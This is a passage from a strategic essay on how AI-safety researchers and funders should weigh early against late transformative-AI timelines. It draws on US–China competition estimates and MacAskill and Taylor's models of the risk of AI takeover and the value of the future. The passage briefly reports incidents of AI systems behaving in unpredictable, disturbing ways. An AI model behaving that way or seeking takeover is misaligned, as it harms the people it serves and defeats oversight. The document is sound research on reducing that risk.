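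The reply *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts, for the sake of argument, that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. It objects to the phrase "dying with dignity" as depressing and demotivating. It proposes "playing to your outs" instead, which means looking for ways to win without deceiving oneself about the odds. One reader worried that this slogan, too, could give people the illusion of having a strategy without directing their attention anywhere useful.

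Kokotajlo's choice to focus on warning shots can pass Yudkowsky's test, because it involves one assumption whose probability he can estimate and include in the calculation. So can a pessimist's decision to plan for late AI because she sees little hope if it comes early. If the chance of success is 1% with early AI and 10% with late AI, and α and everything else are equal, late AI deserves priority as long as she gives it a probability above about 10%. She would make the mistake Yudkowsky describes if she began to expect late AI because her plan depends on it.

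## How does influence change with where AI is built and who controls it?

Kokotajlo favoured early scenarios partly because he thought that the later transformative AI comes, the more likely somebody in Asia is to build it. He relied on chains of acquaintances to spread his ideas, and those chains were shorter and stronger in the US. His former boss, for example, lived in the same house as a top OpenAI researcher. His links to China were much weaker, and his ideas were in English, so he thought he was "orders of magnitude" more likely to have a positive effect in the US.

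Kokotajlo also expected his chains of contacts in the US to weaken, because he thought power over AI would move from OpenAI and DeepMind to larger technology companies and to government projects advised by prestigious academics. He would then be further from the people with that power and have more rivals for their attention.

### Does a country's influence predict a person's?

The commenter used the comparison with GDP to object to treating Americans as a reference class, a group whose average is used to predict its members. They applied the same objection to the community around LessWrong, which does only a small share of American AI work and could gain or lose influence whatever happened to the US.

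The objection works less well against Kokotajlo's argument about chains of acquaintances. GDP is a poor guide to a baker's income, but a baker who sells in only one town should worry if its residents might leave. Similarly, if a Chinese company builds the decisive system, Kokotajlo will struggle to reach the people in charge of it, however successful his career has been.

The commenter was right, though, that Kokotajlo's influence *within* the US could change enormously for personal reasons. Since 2020, his scenario *AI 2027* has attracted wide press coverage, and a commenter under *Broad Timelines* writes that JD Vance, the US vice president, has apparently read his group's work. Few people's influence grows so much, but his case shows that one person's influence can change in ways that an estimate of national influence would not predict.

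A researcher therefore has to estimate who is likely to build AI in each scenario, and then, separately, how well she could reach them.

### MacAskill and Taylor's estimates

The appendix to Forethought's note on leverage contains estimates for three dates at which AI R&D might become fully automated. Some of the estimates concern a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that one country could dominate all the others.

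| Estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill: the US rather than China wins the race to AGI | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| MacAskill: some country gains a decisive advantage | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Taylor: the US gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Taylor: China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |

MacAskill's figures for the race can't be compared directly with Taylor's, because a country could win the race without dominating anyone. If a decisive advantage is equally likely whoever wins, MacAskill's figures imply a 4.5%, 15% or 30% chance that China gains one, depending on the date, which is about half of Taylor's figures. Both sets come from a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose simplifying assumptions MacAskill and Taylor consider too strong.

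### How much location matters

The following calculation is original and uses MacAskill's estimates for the race. Let a person's influence be 1 if AI comes from the country where they are best connected. Their expected influence at each date is the chance that the US wins times their influence in the US, plus the chance that China wins times their influence in China.

| Influence in the US and in China | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Ratio of 2027 to 2045 |
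|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 0.955 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 1 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 and 1 | 0.145 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

Based on location alone, someone with a tenth as much influence in China as in the US should favour the 2027 scenario over the 2045 one by about 1.7 to 1. If they had no influence in China, the ratio would rise only to 1.9 to 1. Whether Kokotajlo was right about "orders of magnitude" therefore hardly matters, because the US still has an even chance of leading in 2045. For location alone to favour the early scenario by 5 to 1, the chance of an American lead in 2045 would have to be below 19%.

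Taylor's figures make the effect slightly larger. Counting only cases where one of the two countries gains a decisive advantage, the ratio is 1.9 with a tenth of one's influence in China and 2.2 with none. MacAskill's estimates give a ratio below 1.2 between 2027 and 2035, which is small enough to ignore given how rough the inputs are.

The third row could describe an engineer who publishes a safety technique that any developer would want because it makes products more reliable, so she doesn't need contacts in China. The last row describes a researcher whose contacts are in China, and who should favour the late scenario by nearly 4 to 1.

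These ratios depend on the assumption that influence in each country stays constant, which is where the commenter's objection matters most. In the second row, an American whose influence at home grew by about 3.4% a year between 2027 and 2045 would have as much expected influence in the late scenario as in the early one. Influence can easily grow that fast over a career, but a career can also end. Location is a reason to favour early scenarios, but a weaker one than neglect, for which Cotton-Barratt's models give factors of 3 and 15.

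### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the US. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Those data stop in December 2025, but later estimates are similar. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, based on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months.

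Other reports describe near parity. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's AI Index found a performance gap of 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. But a gap that is small in percentage terms can still take months to close. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, about 5% below OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored 152. OpenAI had released a model scoring 144.9 in April, more than seven months earlier. Months are the more useful unit here because estimating who will reach transformative AI first requires knowing how long the follower would need to catch up.

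The strongest recent evidence for parity was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. That is a narrow skill, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

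By late November the lead had grown again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, although a recent change to the index accounts for a little of the difference. The article warns that China could fall up to nine months behind. However, it starts from Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were three to six months behind the frontier, and treats this as a gap between countries.

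Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. This doesn't mean that China is four months behind, because OpenAI has also released open-weight models and some of Alibaba's best models are closed. But whenever the best open model is Chinese, China's lag can't be longer than the lag of open models.

Public releases may also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, adds about two months to the estimate because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Adding this to Epoch's average makes the gap about nine months.

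### Chips, copying and the reach of American work

The American lead in AI looks small compared with the difference in computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the top US companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese rivals, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Past trends suggest this should produce a lead of about 13 months. The think tank estimates that Chinese companies close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

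ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream. The companies also buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and pick up ideas from published research and gossip. Kokotajlo guessed in 2020 that American innovations would reach China in less than a year on average, and the evidence so far supports his guess.

Both advantages are now under pressure. Tom's Hardware reports that the US has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. One of those companies, Zhipu, has reportedly delayed its releases as a result. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

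Chinese dependence on American models also gives people in the US some influence in China, even if they know no one there. If a safety technique changes how an American model behaves, some of that behaviour may carry over to Chinese models trained on its outputs, and Chinese engineers can read the paper describing the technique. Someone whose work spreads this way might have well over a tenth as much influence in China as in the US. But a company can copy an ability without copying the safeguards around it, and Chinese companies would have less need to copy American models if China had taken the lead. This kind of influence would therefore be weakest in scenarios where China builds transformative AI first.

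### Could the lead change hands by 2045?

A reader of MacAskill and Taylor's note on LessWrong asked why the US would lose its lead on longer timelines, and whether they thought the US had been lucky and would regress to the mean. The reader called the loss of this lead "a major premise that goes almost completely unexplained".

A simple original calculation shows how much of MacAskill's forecast random change could explain. Suppose that the US is nine months ahead at the end of 2026 and that the gap then changes at random, typically by about four months in a year, with no tendency in either direction. The chance that China is ahead would be about 1% after one year, 23% after nine years and 30% after 19. MacAskill's corresponding figures are 5%, 20% and 50%. Random change could therefore account for the 2035 estimate, but not the 2045 one. However large the random changes are, the country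 that starts behind has less than a 50% chance of being ahead, so an even chance requires some reason to expect China to gain ground.

Forethought gives reasons, but it doesn't derive the numbers from them. The US currently controls the supply chain for advanced chips, but China may learn to make its own. A late takeoff is also more likely to depend on building huge numbers of chips, and China may be better at expanding industrial production quickly. Ord adds in *Broad Timelines* that US export controls may backfire by 2035, because they will have given China 13 years and a strong incentive to build a chip industry. He says the White House considered this danger when drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. China may also have invaded Taiwan by 2035, which would deprive the West of its biggest source of chips.

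This all depends on chips, and the other advantages people often cite for China are weaker. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but argues that electricity can't make up for a lack of chips. She also doesn't expect Chinese data to help much, because companies in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

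The evidence on talent is more mixed. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to Qian. Yet 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that more and more of them are staying there to work. These findings can both be true because Qian's figure covers only researchers who had already moved, but the choices of today's students matter more for 2045.

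Kokotajlo and the commenter disagreed about whether resources or ideas limit progress. Kokotajlo thought building AI would become more like building a large dam than inventing something, whereas the commenter expected clever new methods to matter at least as much and thought the US was far better at producing them. The estimates based on computing power support Kokotajlo's view. For now, though, the US holds the scarce resource, so his view is a reason to expect a Chinese lead only if China solves its chip problem.

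Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the Chinese government's strategy as accepting that its models may be one or two years behind for the next ten years, while putting AI into robots, drones and weapons faster than the US does. It also says that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence. If that is right, China is less likely to take the lead in AI models before the mid-2030s, but it could still do so later. Even while the US has the best models, people deploying cheaper Chinese systems could make many of the important decisions if AI transforms the world mainly through widespread use.

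### Would a government be harder to influence than a company?

Kokotajlo's worry about government projects, which Forethought shares, applies even if the US keeps its lead. The AI safety community is unusually close to today's leading companies, because many of its members work at them or collaborate with them. It can get these companies to consider even niche concerns, such as whether digital minds could be sentient. MacAskill and Taylor expect government control to become more likely as timelines lengthen, and they think decision-makers in a government project would be harder to reach, even with the extra years to make political contacts.

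The shift that Kokotajlo predicted in 2020 has not happened so far. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are still among the leaders, along with Anthropic, and all three are companies or parts of companies. The US government influences them from outside, by testing models and restricting the sale and rental of chips.

Governments also seem less receptive at the moment. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have backed some kind of slowdown, while neither the Trump administration nor Beijing appears willing. This reluctance is useful evidence about 2027 but weak evidence about 2035, when somebody else will be president. Ord thinks unemployment could be in double digits by then and public feeling about AI very strong, which could make politicians much easier to persuade.

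An invented example shows how much it could matter who controls the leading project. Suppose that the chance of a government running the leading American project is 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2045, and that a researcher has a fifth as much influence over a government project as over an American company's. If she has a tenth as much influence over a project in China, then with MacAskill's estimates her expected influence is about 0.88 in the early scenario and 0.35 in the late one, where 1 is her influence over an American company's project. Including the chance of government control raises the ratio of early to late influence from 1.7 to 2.5.

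The answer can be the opposite for a civil servant. If he has a fifth as much influence over a company as over a government project, with everything else the same, his expected influence is 0.27 in the early scenario and 0.35 in the late one, so he should slightly favour the late scenario even though the US is less likely to lead in it. Whether government control is a reason to favour early AI depends on whom a person can influence.

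### Do worried staff change what companies do?

Access to an AI company gives little influence if nobody inside can change its course. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* claimed that employees of AI companies have no agency, because the companies exist to build AGI and are structured so that they can't slow down voluntarily. Another replied that employees affect what happens by choosing to work there and to stay.

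Events in 2026 count somewhat against the first commenter. In July, company staff published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged to match this at OpenAI. The similar titles and the order of events suggest that the staff had some effect. But El Financiero links the companies' change in position to a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways, which might have led to the same commitments without the letter.

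The commitments also concern access, and a company can admit evaluators without slowing down. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and its report changed several prominent forecasts, which shows that access can matter. Anthropic still kept control, since it decided which parts of the report to redact. The evidence supports the view that worried staff and outsiders can affect what a leading company discloses, but it is much weaker support for the view that they can affect how fast the company builds.

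Competition with China further limits the influence of staff at American AI companies. In an essay Qian quotes, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. If he is right, staff who want a slowdown could get one of at most about nine months today, and none in a late scenario where the two countries are level. They would lose influence even if their company stayed in the United States.

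ChinaTalk disputes the premise. Chinese companies learn from new American models, so if American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese ones would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap might barely change. This argument is stronger for delayed releases than for cuts in computing power, which ChinaTalk expects would use up part of the lead. Qian also doubts that a bigger lead would make Americans willing to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, none had a clear answer.

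### What follows for where people work

Expanding AI safety research in China is worth more the later AI comes. On MacAskill's estimates, raising one's influence there from 0.1 to 0.2 of the American level adds 0.005 to expected influence in 2027, 0.02 in 2035 and 0.05 in 2045. An equal increase in the US adds 0.095, 0.08 and 0.05. If the three dates are equally likely, the increase in the US is worth three times as much on average. Working on the increase in China is therefore better only for someone who could achieve it with less than a third of the effort.

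Some people probably could. A Mandarin speaker with friends at a Chinese company may find the first few steps easy, whereas an American with a crowded network in San Francisco may struggle to add to it. According to Qian, 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the US are of Chinese origin. Many of them may know people in both countries, although either government could distrust such contacts. Some of this work must start before China is about to take the lead, because trust between researchers takes years to build and politics may make it harder to start later.

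The influence of policy work in middle powers, countries that have some influence over AI but no leading project, depends less on who wins. Suppose a British official's influence is 0.2 whether the leading company is American or Chinese. Where that company is based then gives her no reason to prioritise either early or late AI scenarios. Middle powers can influence AI by testing models and regulating data centres. The UK's AI Security Institute took part in the tests of Kimi K3, and the Asian data centres that rented chips to Chinese companies are subject to their host countries' laws. Testing a model takes weeks, so it can help even if AI comes soon, but a treaty may take a decade.

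US citizenship is most useful in the early scenarios, where the US will almost certainly lead, but this mainly helps people who already have it. Someone who needs eight years to acquire it would have it too late for AI in 2027 and barely in time for 2035, and by 2045 the US has only an even chance of leading. Citizenship is more valuable if the government controls AI, since most US federal jobs require it. But a Chinese researcher who becomes American might lose influence in China, which doesn't recognise dual nationality and is as likely as the US to lead in 2045.

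## How does the value of the future after AI change the comparison?

Most calculations so far have assumed that the same amount is at stake whenever transformative AI arrives. But avoiding AI takeover doesn't guarantee a good future, and the chance of a good future may depend on when AI arrives. For example, a few people in one company or government might end up running the world if it comes in 2027, while China might lead if it comes in 2045. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point does more good in the scenario where the future without a takeover is likely to be better.

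MacAskill and Taylor tried to estimate this difference in their January 2026 note for Forethought. They think people who compare timelines often consider how much risk they could remove in each scenario but forget to consider how valuable removing it would be.

### Two kinds of impact

Let P be the chance of avoiding AI takeover in a given scenario, and K the value of the future if there is no takeover. MacAskill and Taylor measure K on a scale where 0 is the value of a future after AI takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future. The scenario's expected value is then P × K, which they draw as the area of a rectangle with width P and height K. They call the value of raising P takeover impact and the value of raising K trajectory impact. Preventing people from using AI to stage a coup is one way to raise K.

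If a project raises P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁, the total gain is

(P₁ − P₀) K₀ + P₁ (K₁ − K₀)

where the first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact. With P at 80% and K at 0.2, raising P by one percentage point adds 0.002, while raising K by 0.01 adds 0.008.

The value of each kind of work therefore depends on a term that the work does not change. Research that makes takeover less likely does more good if the future it saves is a good one, and work against coups does more good if other people prevent takeover. In the allocation rule, K is the value at stake for takeover work, and P has the same role for work on the quality of the future.

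### The four probabilities in the appendix

To estimate K, MacAskill and Taylor assumed that almost all the expected value lies in near-best futures. They then listed four things that would probably prevent one:

- extreme concentration of power, with fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all the world's resources
- a catastrophe other than AI takeover, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers, that ends civilisation or leaves it permanently worse
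- too few people with good enough values, meaning values that would become near-best ones after careful reflection
- a failure of reflection or compromise, in which people lock in their values too early, for example, or groups with different values can't agree on trades that would benefit them all.

Each of them estimated the chance of avoiding each danger on the list, given no takeover and given that the world had avoided the dangers above it. Multiplying the four figures gives K. A fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future once all four dangers are avoided, was set to 1 at every date, so the products overstate how good the future is likely to be. If that chance is the same at every date, it cancels out of comparisons between dates.

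| Chance of avoiding or securing | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
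| Product, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product, recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, so the published 0.14 is too low. Correcting it reduces her ratio of the 2035 value to the 2045 value from 1.93 to 1.75 but doesn't change the order of the three dates.

MacAskill's products are about a quarter of Taylor's, mainly because he gives some weight to the view that only people already sympathetic to broadly utilitarian ideas have good enough values. This disagreement hardly affects the choice between dates, because both put 2035 well ahead. It matters more for the choice between kinds of work, because a lower K makes preventing takeover less valuable compared with improving what comes afterwards.

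### Why the middle date does best

A later date gives the world eight to 18 more years of progress in science, philosophy and the design of institutions. It should also bring a slower takeoff, giving institutions more time to respond. MacAskill and Taylor expect this to help most with problems that nearly everybody would want to solve, such as pandemics, and least with the corruption of people's values, which fewer people would recognise as a problem.

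Waiting also has downsides. Each year before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may add some risk of war or an engineered pandemic, which is why the second row of the table falls slightly with time. A larger downside in their estimates is the growing chance that China gains a decisive advantage.

Taylor puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gains a decisive advantage. If the US gains it, she puts the risk at 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. Combined with her estimates of who gains the advantage, these figures give a total risk of about 24% in 2027, 21% in 2035 and 27% in 2045. Most of the risk comes from an American coup in the 2027 scenario and from Chinese dominance in the 2045 scenario.

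MacAskill and Taylor say concentration of power is the main thing that lowers the value of early scenarios. In the table, however, the row for extreme concentration accounts for less than a fifth of the gap between 2027 and 2035, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. Most of the gap comes from the rows for good enough values and for reflection or compromise. Their explanation works only if concentration of power also includes milder cases, such as control by 100 people, which they counted under good enough values.

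### The threshold for working on 2027

Takeover work on the 2027 scenario has more leverage than work on the 2035 one if

(risk reduction in 2027) × K(2027) > (risk reduction in 2035) × K(2035)

Leaving aside how likely each date is, 2027 takes priority only for someone who can reduce the risk at least K(2035)/K(2027) times as much in 2027 as in 2035. This ratio is 0.27/0.21, or 1.29, with Taylor's published figures, and 0.068/0.044, or 1.54, with MacAskill's. The reduction therefore has to be at least 29% larger in 2027 with Taylor's figures and 54% larger with MacAskill's, or 31% and 56% without rounding.

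The same calculation gives a higher threshold for 2045. To prefer it to 2035, a person would have to cut the risk there by 58% to 93% more than in 2035 according to the note, or 62% to 75% more after the correction.

MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start at once meet the condition for 2027. Earlier estimates suggest that many of them do. Early work easily passes both thresholds if it achieves three times as much because fewer people are doing it, as in the lower of Cotton-Barratt's two results. A difference in risk alone might not be enough. On the logistic curve, a 70% chance of success in 2027 and an 80% chance in 2035 would make effort 1.31 times as effective in 2027, which only matches Taylor's threshold.

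They recommend that funders focus on dates closer to 2035, because large sums take time to spend well. They think work on AI takeover has the most leverage if AI R&D becomes fully automated in two to ten years, and they suggest that direct workers aim at the early part of that range and funders at the later part.

### The early window is closing

The shortest scenario in the note has AI R&D fully automated by the end of 2027. That was about 23 months away when MacAskill and Taylor published the note, and is 12 months away at the end of 2026. The 2035 scenario has also lost 11 months over that period, but it started with about 119.

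If the risk someone can remove were proportional to the time left, a 2 to 1 advantage in January for the 2027 scenario would shrink to about 1.15 to 1 by the end of the year, which is below both thresholds. This assumption is too pessimistic for people who already hold important posts, since they may do most of their good in the last few weeks. It is more realistic for a researcher who would need six months to change jobs.

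The advice to work on scenarios about two years away now refers to the end of 2028, but the note gives no estimates for that date. Interpolating linearly between the 2027 and 2035 values would give thresholds of about 26% and 46% for 2028. The extra year therefore makes little difference to the value of the future, though it could greatly affect what someone has time to finish.

### Work on the quality of the future

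For people trying to improve futures without takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend focusing on scenarios where AI arrives more than ten years from now, such as in 2045. They expect takeover to be less likely if AI comes late. They don't know whether people could also improve the future more then, because people would have better understanding and more resources but weaker connections to the projects building AI.

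The strength of this argument depends on how much P differs between the scenarios, and the note gives no numbers for P. In a comment under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill says that his usual illustration puts existential risk at 20%, and that his own estimate is a little lower. His figure covers anything that locks in a future of almost no value, so it isn't an estimate of AI takeover alone. But if the risk is that low, P can't vary much. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 75% in 2027 and 90% in 2045, the argument would favour the late scenario by only 1.2 to 1. For a pessimist who put the chances at 10% and 40%, the ratio would be 4 to 1.

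For an optimist, the choice depends mostly on the term MacAskill and Taylor are unsure about. A researcher whose influence depends on contacts at American companies could easily see it fall by more than a factor of 1.2 by 2045, because China or a government project may be in charge by then. Someone building a new field might gain far more influence than that from the extra years.

The comparison also depends on which problem a person works on. On Taylor's figures, a project that removed a tenth of the risk of a US coup would raise K by about 0.005 in 2027 but 0.0005 in 2045, because in the late scenario coups are less likely and the US is less likely to be dominant. Even though the higher chance of avoiding takeover gives 2045 a 1.2-to-1 advantage, this work would do more than eight times as much good in 2027. The general advice to aim late is therefore wrong for preventing US coups, unless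 removing a tenth of the risk is much easier in 2045.

The advice fits other problems better. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Trammell, discusses who should control resources beyond the solar system and what rights AI systems should have. Work on such questions may take years to produce results, as AI safety work did, and MacAskill and Trammell think this work looks more promising if AGI is at least three years away.

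They also expect this work to stay neglected. Most people don't want to die, so governments and donors will probably spend more on preventing catastrophe as the danger becomes obvious. They calculate that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. There is no similar demand for using distant galaxies well. The usual reason to avoid late scenarios, that many other people will be working on them by then, is therefore weaker for this work. Results may also be harder to get, because few people care about the outcome.

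Greenblatt, who favours short timelines, said he was most sympathetic to the counterargument that much of the field's work should go towards better futures and that such work has more leverage on long timelines. He disagreed with both claims but was very uncertain.

### How much can the guesses bear?

Taylor calls most of her inputs "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last row of the table. If he had given the same figure for 2027 as for 2035 in that row, his threshold for working on 2027 would have been 30% instead of 56%.

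Small changes in the estimates can also reverse the order. If Taylor had put the last two probabilities four percentage points higher for 2027 and four points lower for 2035, the products would have been 0.243 for 2027 and 0.239 for 2035. MacAskill and Taylor first expected the future to be most valuable on long timelines, because short ones seemed so chaotic. After doing the calculation they were unsure, and they say that making the estimates "on a different day" could easily have put short timelines first.

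MacAskill and Taylor both put 2035 first, but their agreement is weak evidence for that ranking because they worked on the note together and MacAskill credits one of his considerations to Taylor. They consider the numbers less important than the idea that K belongs in the calculation.

The guesses still help rule out large effects. On either set of figures, no date is worth twice as much as another. Differences in neglect or personal influence can be several times larger, so someone with a strong reason of that kind to choose a date can mostly ignore K. K matters more to a funder who finds two dates otherwise about equal.

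### Would a future led by China be worth less?

The low values for 2045 depend partly on a judgement about China. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a forum post from April 2025, asked whether anybody had justified the usual assumption that AGI would be better under the US government than under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

Delaney attempted an answer that October in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*. Taking a fairly utilitarian view, he thinks average welfare in such a future might be quite high. A government that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to police speech, though he is far from confident about this because entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely loosened their control. Superintelligent planning might also avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. But he expects a CCP-led future to miss most of its potential value, because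 the best futures may require moral ideas that nobody has thought of yet, and pluralistic societies seem better at finding and accepting them. He blames the system of government rather than Chinese culture, noting that Taiwan shares much of the culture but is far more liberal.

This argument depends on what counts as a good future. If a pleasant life for everyone is close to the best possible outcome, Delaney's account gives little reason to value a Chinese-led future much less. But political freedom could matter enormously if, as MacAskill and Taylor assume, nearly all the value lies in rare, near-best futures.

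Some readers doubted that the West would do better. One commenter said that belief in eternal divine punishment is also more common in the West, and slightly preferred a CCP-led future while thinking both very risky. A researcher replied with a survey of more than 1,000 people, in which 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of Americans consistently endorsed extreme, eternal punishment, but warned that online surveys are unreliable on such abstract questions. The few people who control AI could also hold very different views from the public.

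A commenter under *China won't win the AI race* (2026) objected more directly to the 50% figure, arguing that American presidents have also sought power successfully and that one who controlled AGI might use it to keep power permanently. Taylor's estimates allow for this, but they put the danger in 2045 seven times higher under Chinese dominance than under American dominance.

If a Chinese advantage carried only the risk that Taylor assigns to an American one, her product would be about 0.22 for 2027, 0.31 for 2035 and 0.20 for 2045. The middle date would still come first, because the values in the later rows of her table also fall after 2035. Over half of the drop from 2035 to 2045 comes from the last row, which covers her worry that AI will spread harmful ideas or distort people's values.

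MacAskill's result is more sensitive. Most of the drop in his estimates comes from the row for good enough values, which he thinks are much less likely if China gains a decisive advantage. The lead of 2035 over 2045 would shrink from a factor of 1.62 to 1.14 if he gave that row the same figure for both years.

China's role can also affect P. The same 2026 post suggests that a ruling party preoccupied with keeping power might stop a dangerous AI sooner than the US would, but acknowledges that officials might hide problems to avoid trouble. Delaney expects the risk of takeover to be higher overall if China leads, because fewer people there work on the risk and China's lead would probably be narrow, leaving little time for safety work. If he is right, a Chinese lead would reduce both the chance of avoiding takeover and the value of avoiding it.

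### Does a scenario's default value matter?

According to an older view, how good or bad the future looks on a given timeline should affect people's plans only by affecting how much they can change it. If AI arrives in a few months and nobody can alter what happens, whether the result will be wonderful or terrible makes no difference to a planner.

In that example the framework gives the same answer, because multiplying K by a risk reduction of zero gives zero. The two approaches also give the same answer about value that will exist whatever happens. Adding the same amount to the futures with and without takeover doesn't change the difference between them, which is what takeover work can gain. Similarly, a high K is not in itself a reason to favour work on the quality of the future, because only the improvement counts and a nearly perfect future has little room for improvement.

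They disagree if "how much they can change it" means percentage points of takeover risk. Here are two invented scenarios with the same expected value:

| | Chance of avoiding takeover | Value without takeover | Expected value | Gain from cutting takeover risk by 1 point | Gain from raising the value by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 90% | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Scenario B | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

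The older view is right that expected value is a poor guide, since it is 0.18 in both rows. But reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth three times as much in Scenario B, while improving the future is worth three times as much in Scenario A. If influence means the change in expected value, it already includes these differences, which resolves the dispute. But most people who compare timelines talk about reducing risk, so they need to multiply the reduction by K.

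*The case for trying to make good futures better* uses a simple model to make a similar point. It assumes a 10% risk of extinction, a 10% chance of a near-best future if humanity survives, and other futures worth 1% as much. On those assumptions, eliminating the risk of extinction does as much good as raising the chance of a near-best future by about 1.2 percentage points. The essay gives 1.9, which doesn't follow from its figures.

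The comparison also depends on the assumption that a future after AI takeover is worth zero. MacAskill and Trammell point out that, from many perspectives, it is very unlikely to be worth exactly nothing. Takeover work gains the difference between K and the value of that future. Setting that value at 0.02 for both dates would raise MacAskill's threshold for working on 2027 from 56% to about 104%. Setting it at −0.02, which is worse than nothing, would lower the threshold to about 39%. Taylor's threshold would stay between 28% and 34% in both cases, because her values for K are much larger.

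### The futures that extra work saves

K is an average over all the futures that avoid takeover, but someone's work may be decisive mainly in the worse ones. MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run case, the future is worth 19% of the best possible one and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run case, the future is worth 1% and the risk is 38%. The average value is 10%. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the expected value of the future they save is only 1.9%.

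This would make preventing catastrophe about a fifth as valuable as it first appears. The logistic curve gives nearly the same result, with an expected value of about 2.4%. The effect could also be the opposite. For example, if far more efficient AI algorithms are possible, takeoff may be more dangerous, but the same amount of computing could support a much better future. MacAskill and Trammell think their first argument is stronger, but accept that this is debatable.

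The discount cancels out of the comparison if it is the same in early and late scenarios, but it may not be. When Taylor estimated the last row of her table, she reasoned that a society that had come through a fast takeoff would have shown itself competent, and she allowed more for this on short timelines. That is reasonable for an average over all the societies that survive. But a society that survives only because of one more researcher has shown much less competence, so her figure for 2027 is probably too high for judging that researcher's work. Lowering it from 50% to 45%, for instance, would raise the threshold for working on 2027 from 31% to about 45%.

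## How are probability and leverage combined into one decision?

A planner applies the allocation rule by multiplying the probability of each scenario by the difference that more work would make in it. But a forecast of when transformative AI arrives may be the wrong one to use, because a person's chance to affect the outcome could end years before the arrival or last long after it.

### Which date to plan around

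Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), argued that people planning careers should care about the point of no return. He defined it as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This could happen long before AI systems control anything, and he gave three examples:

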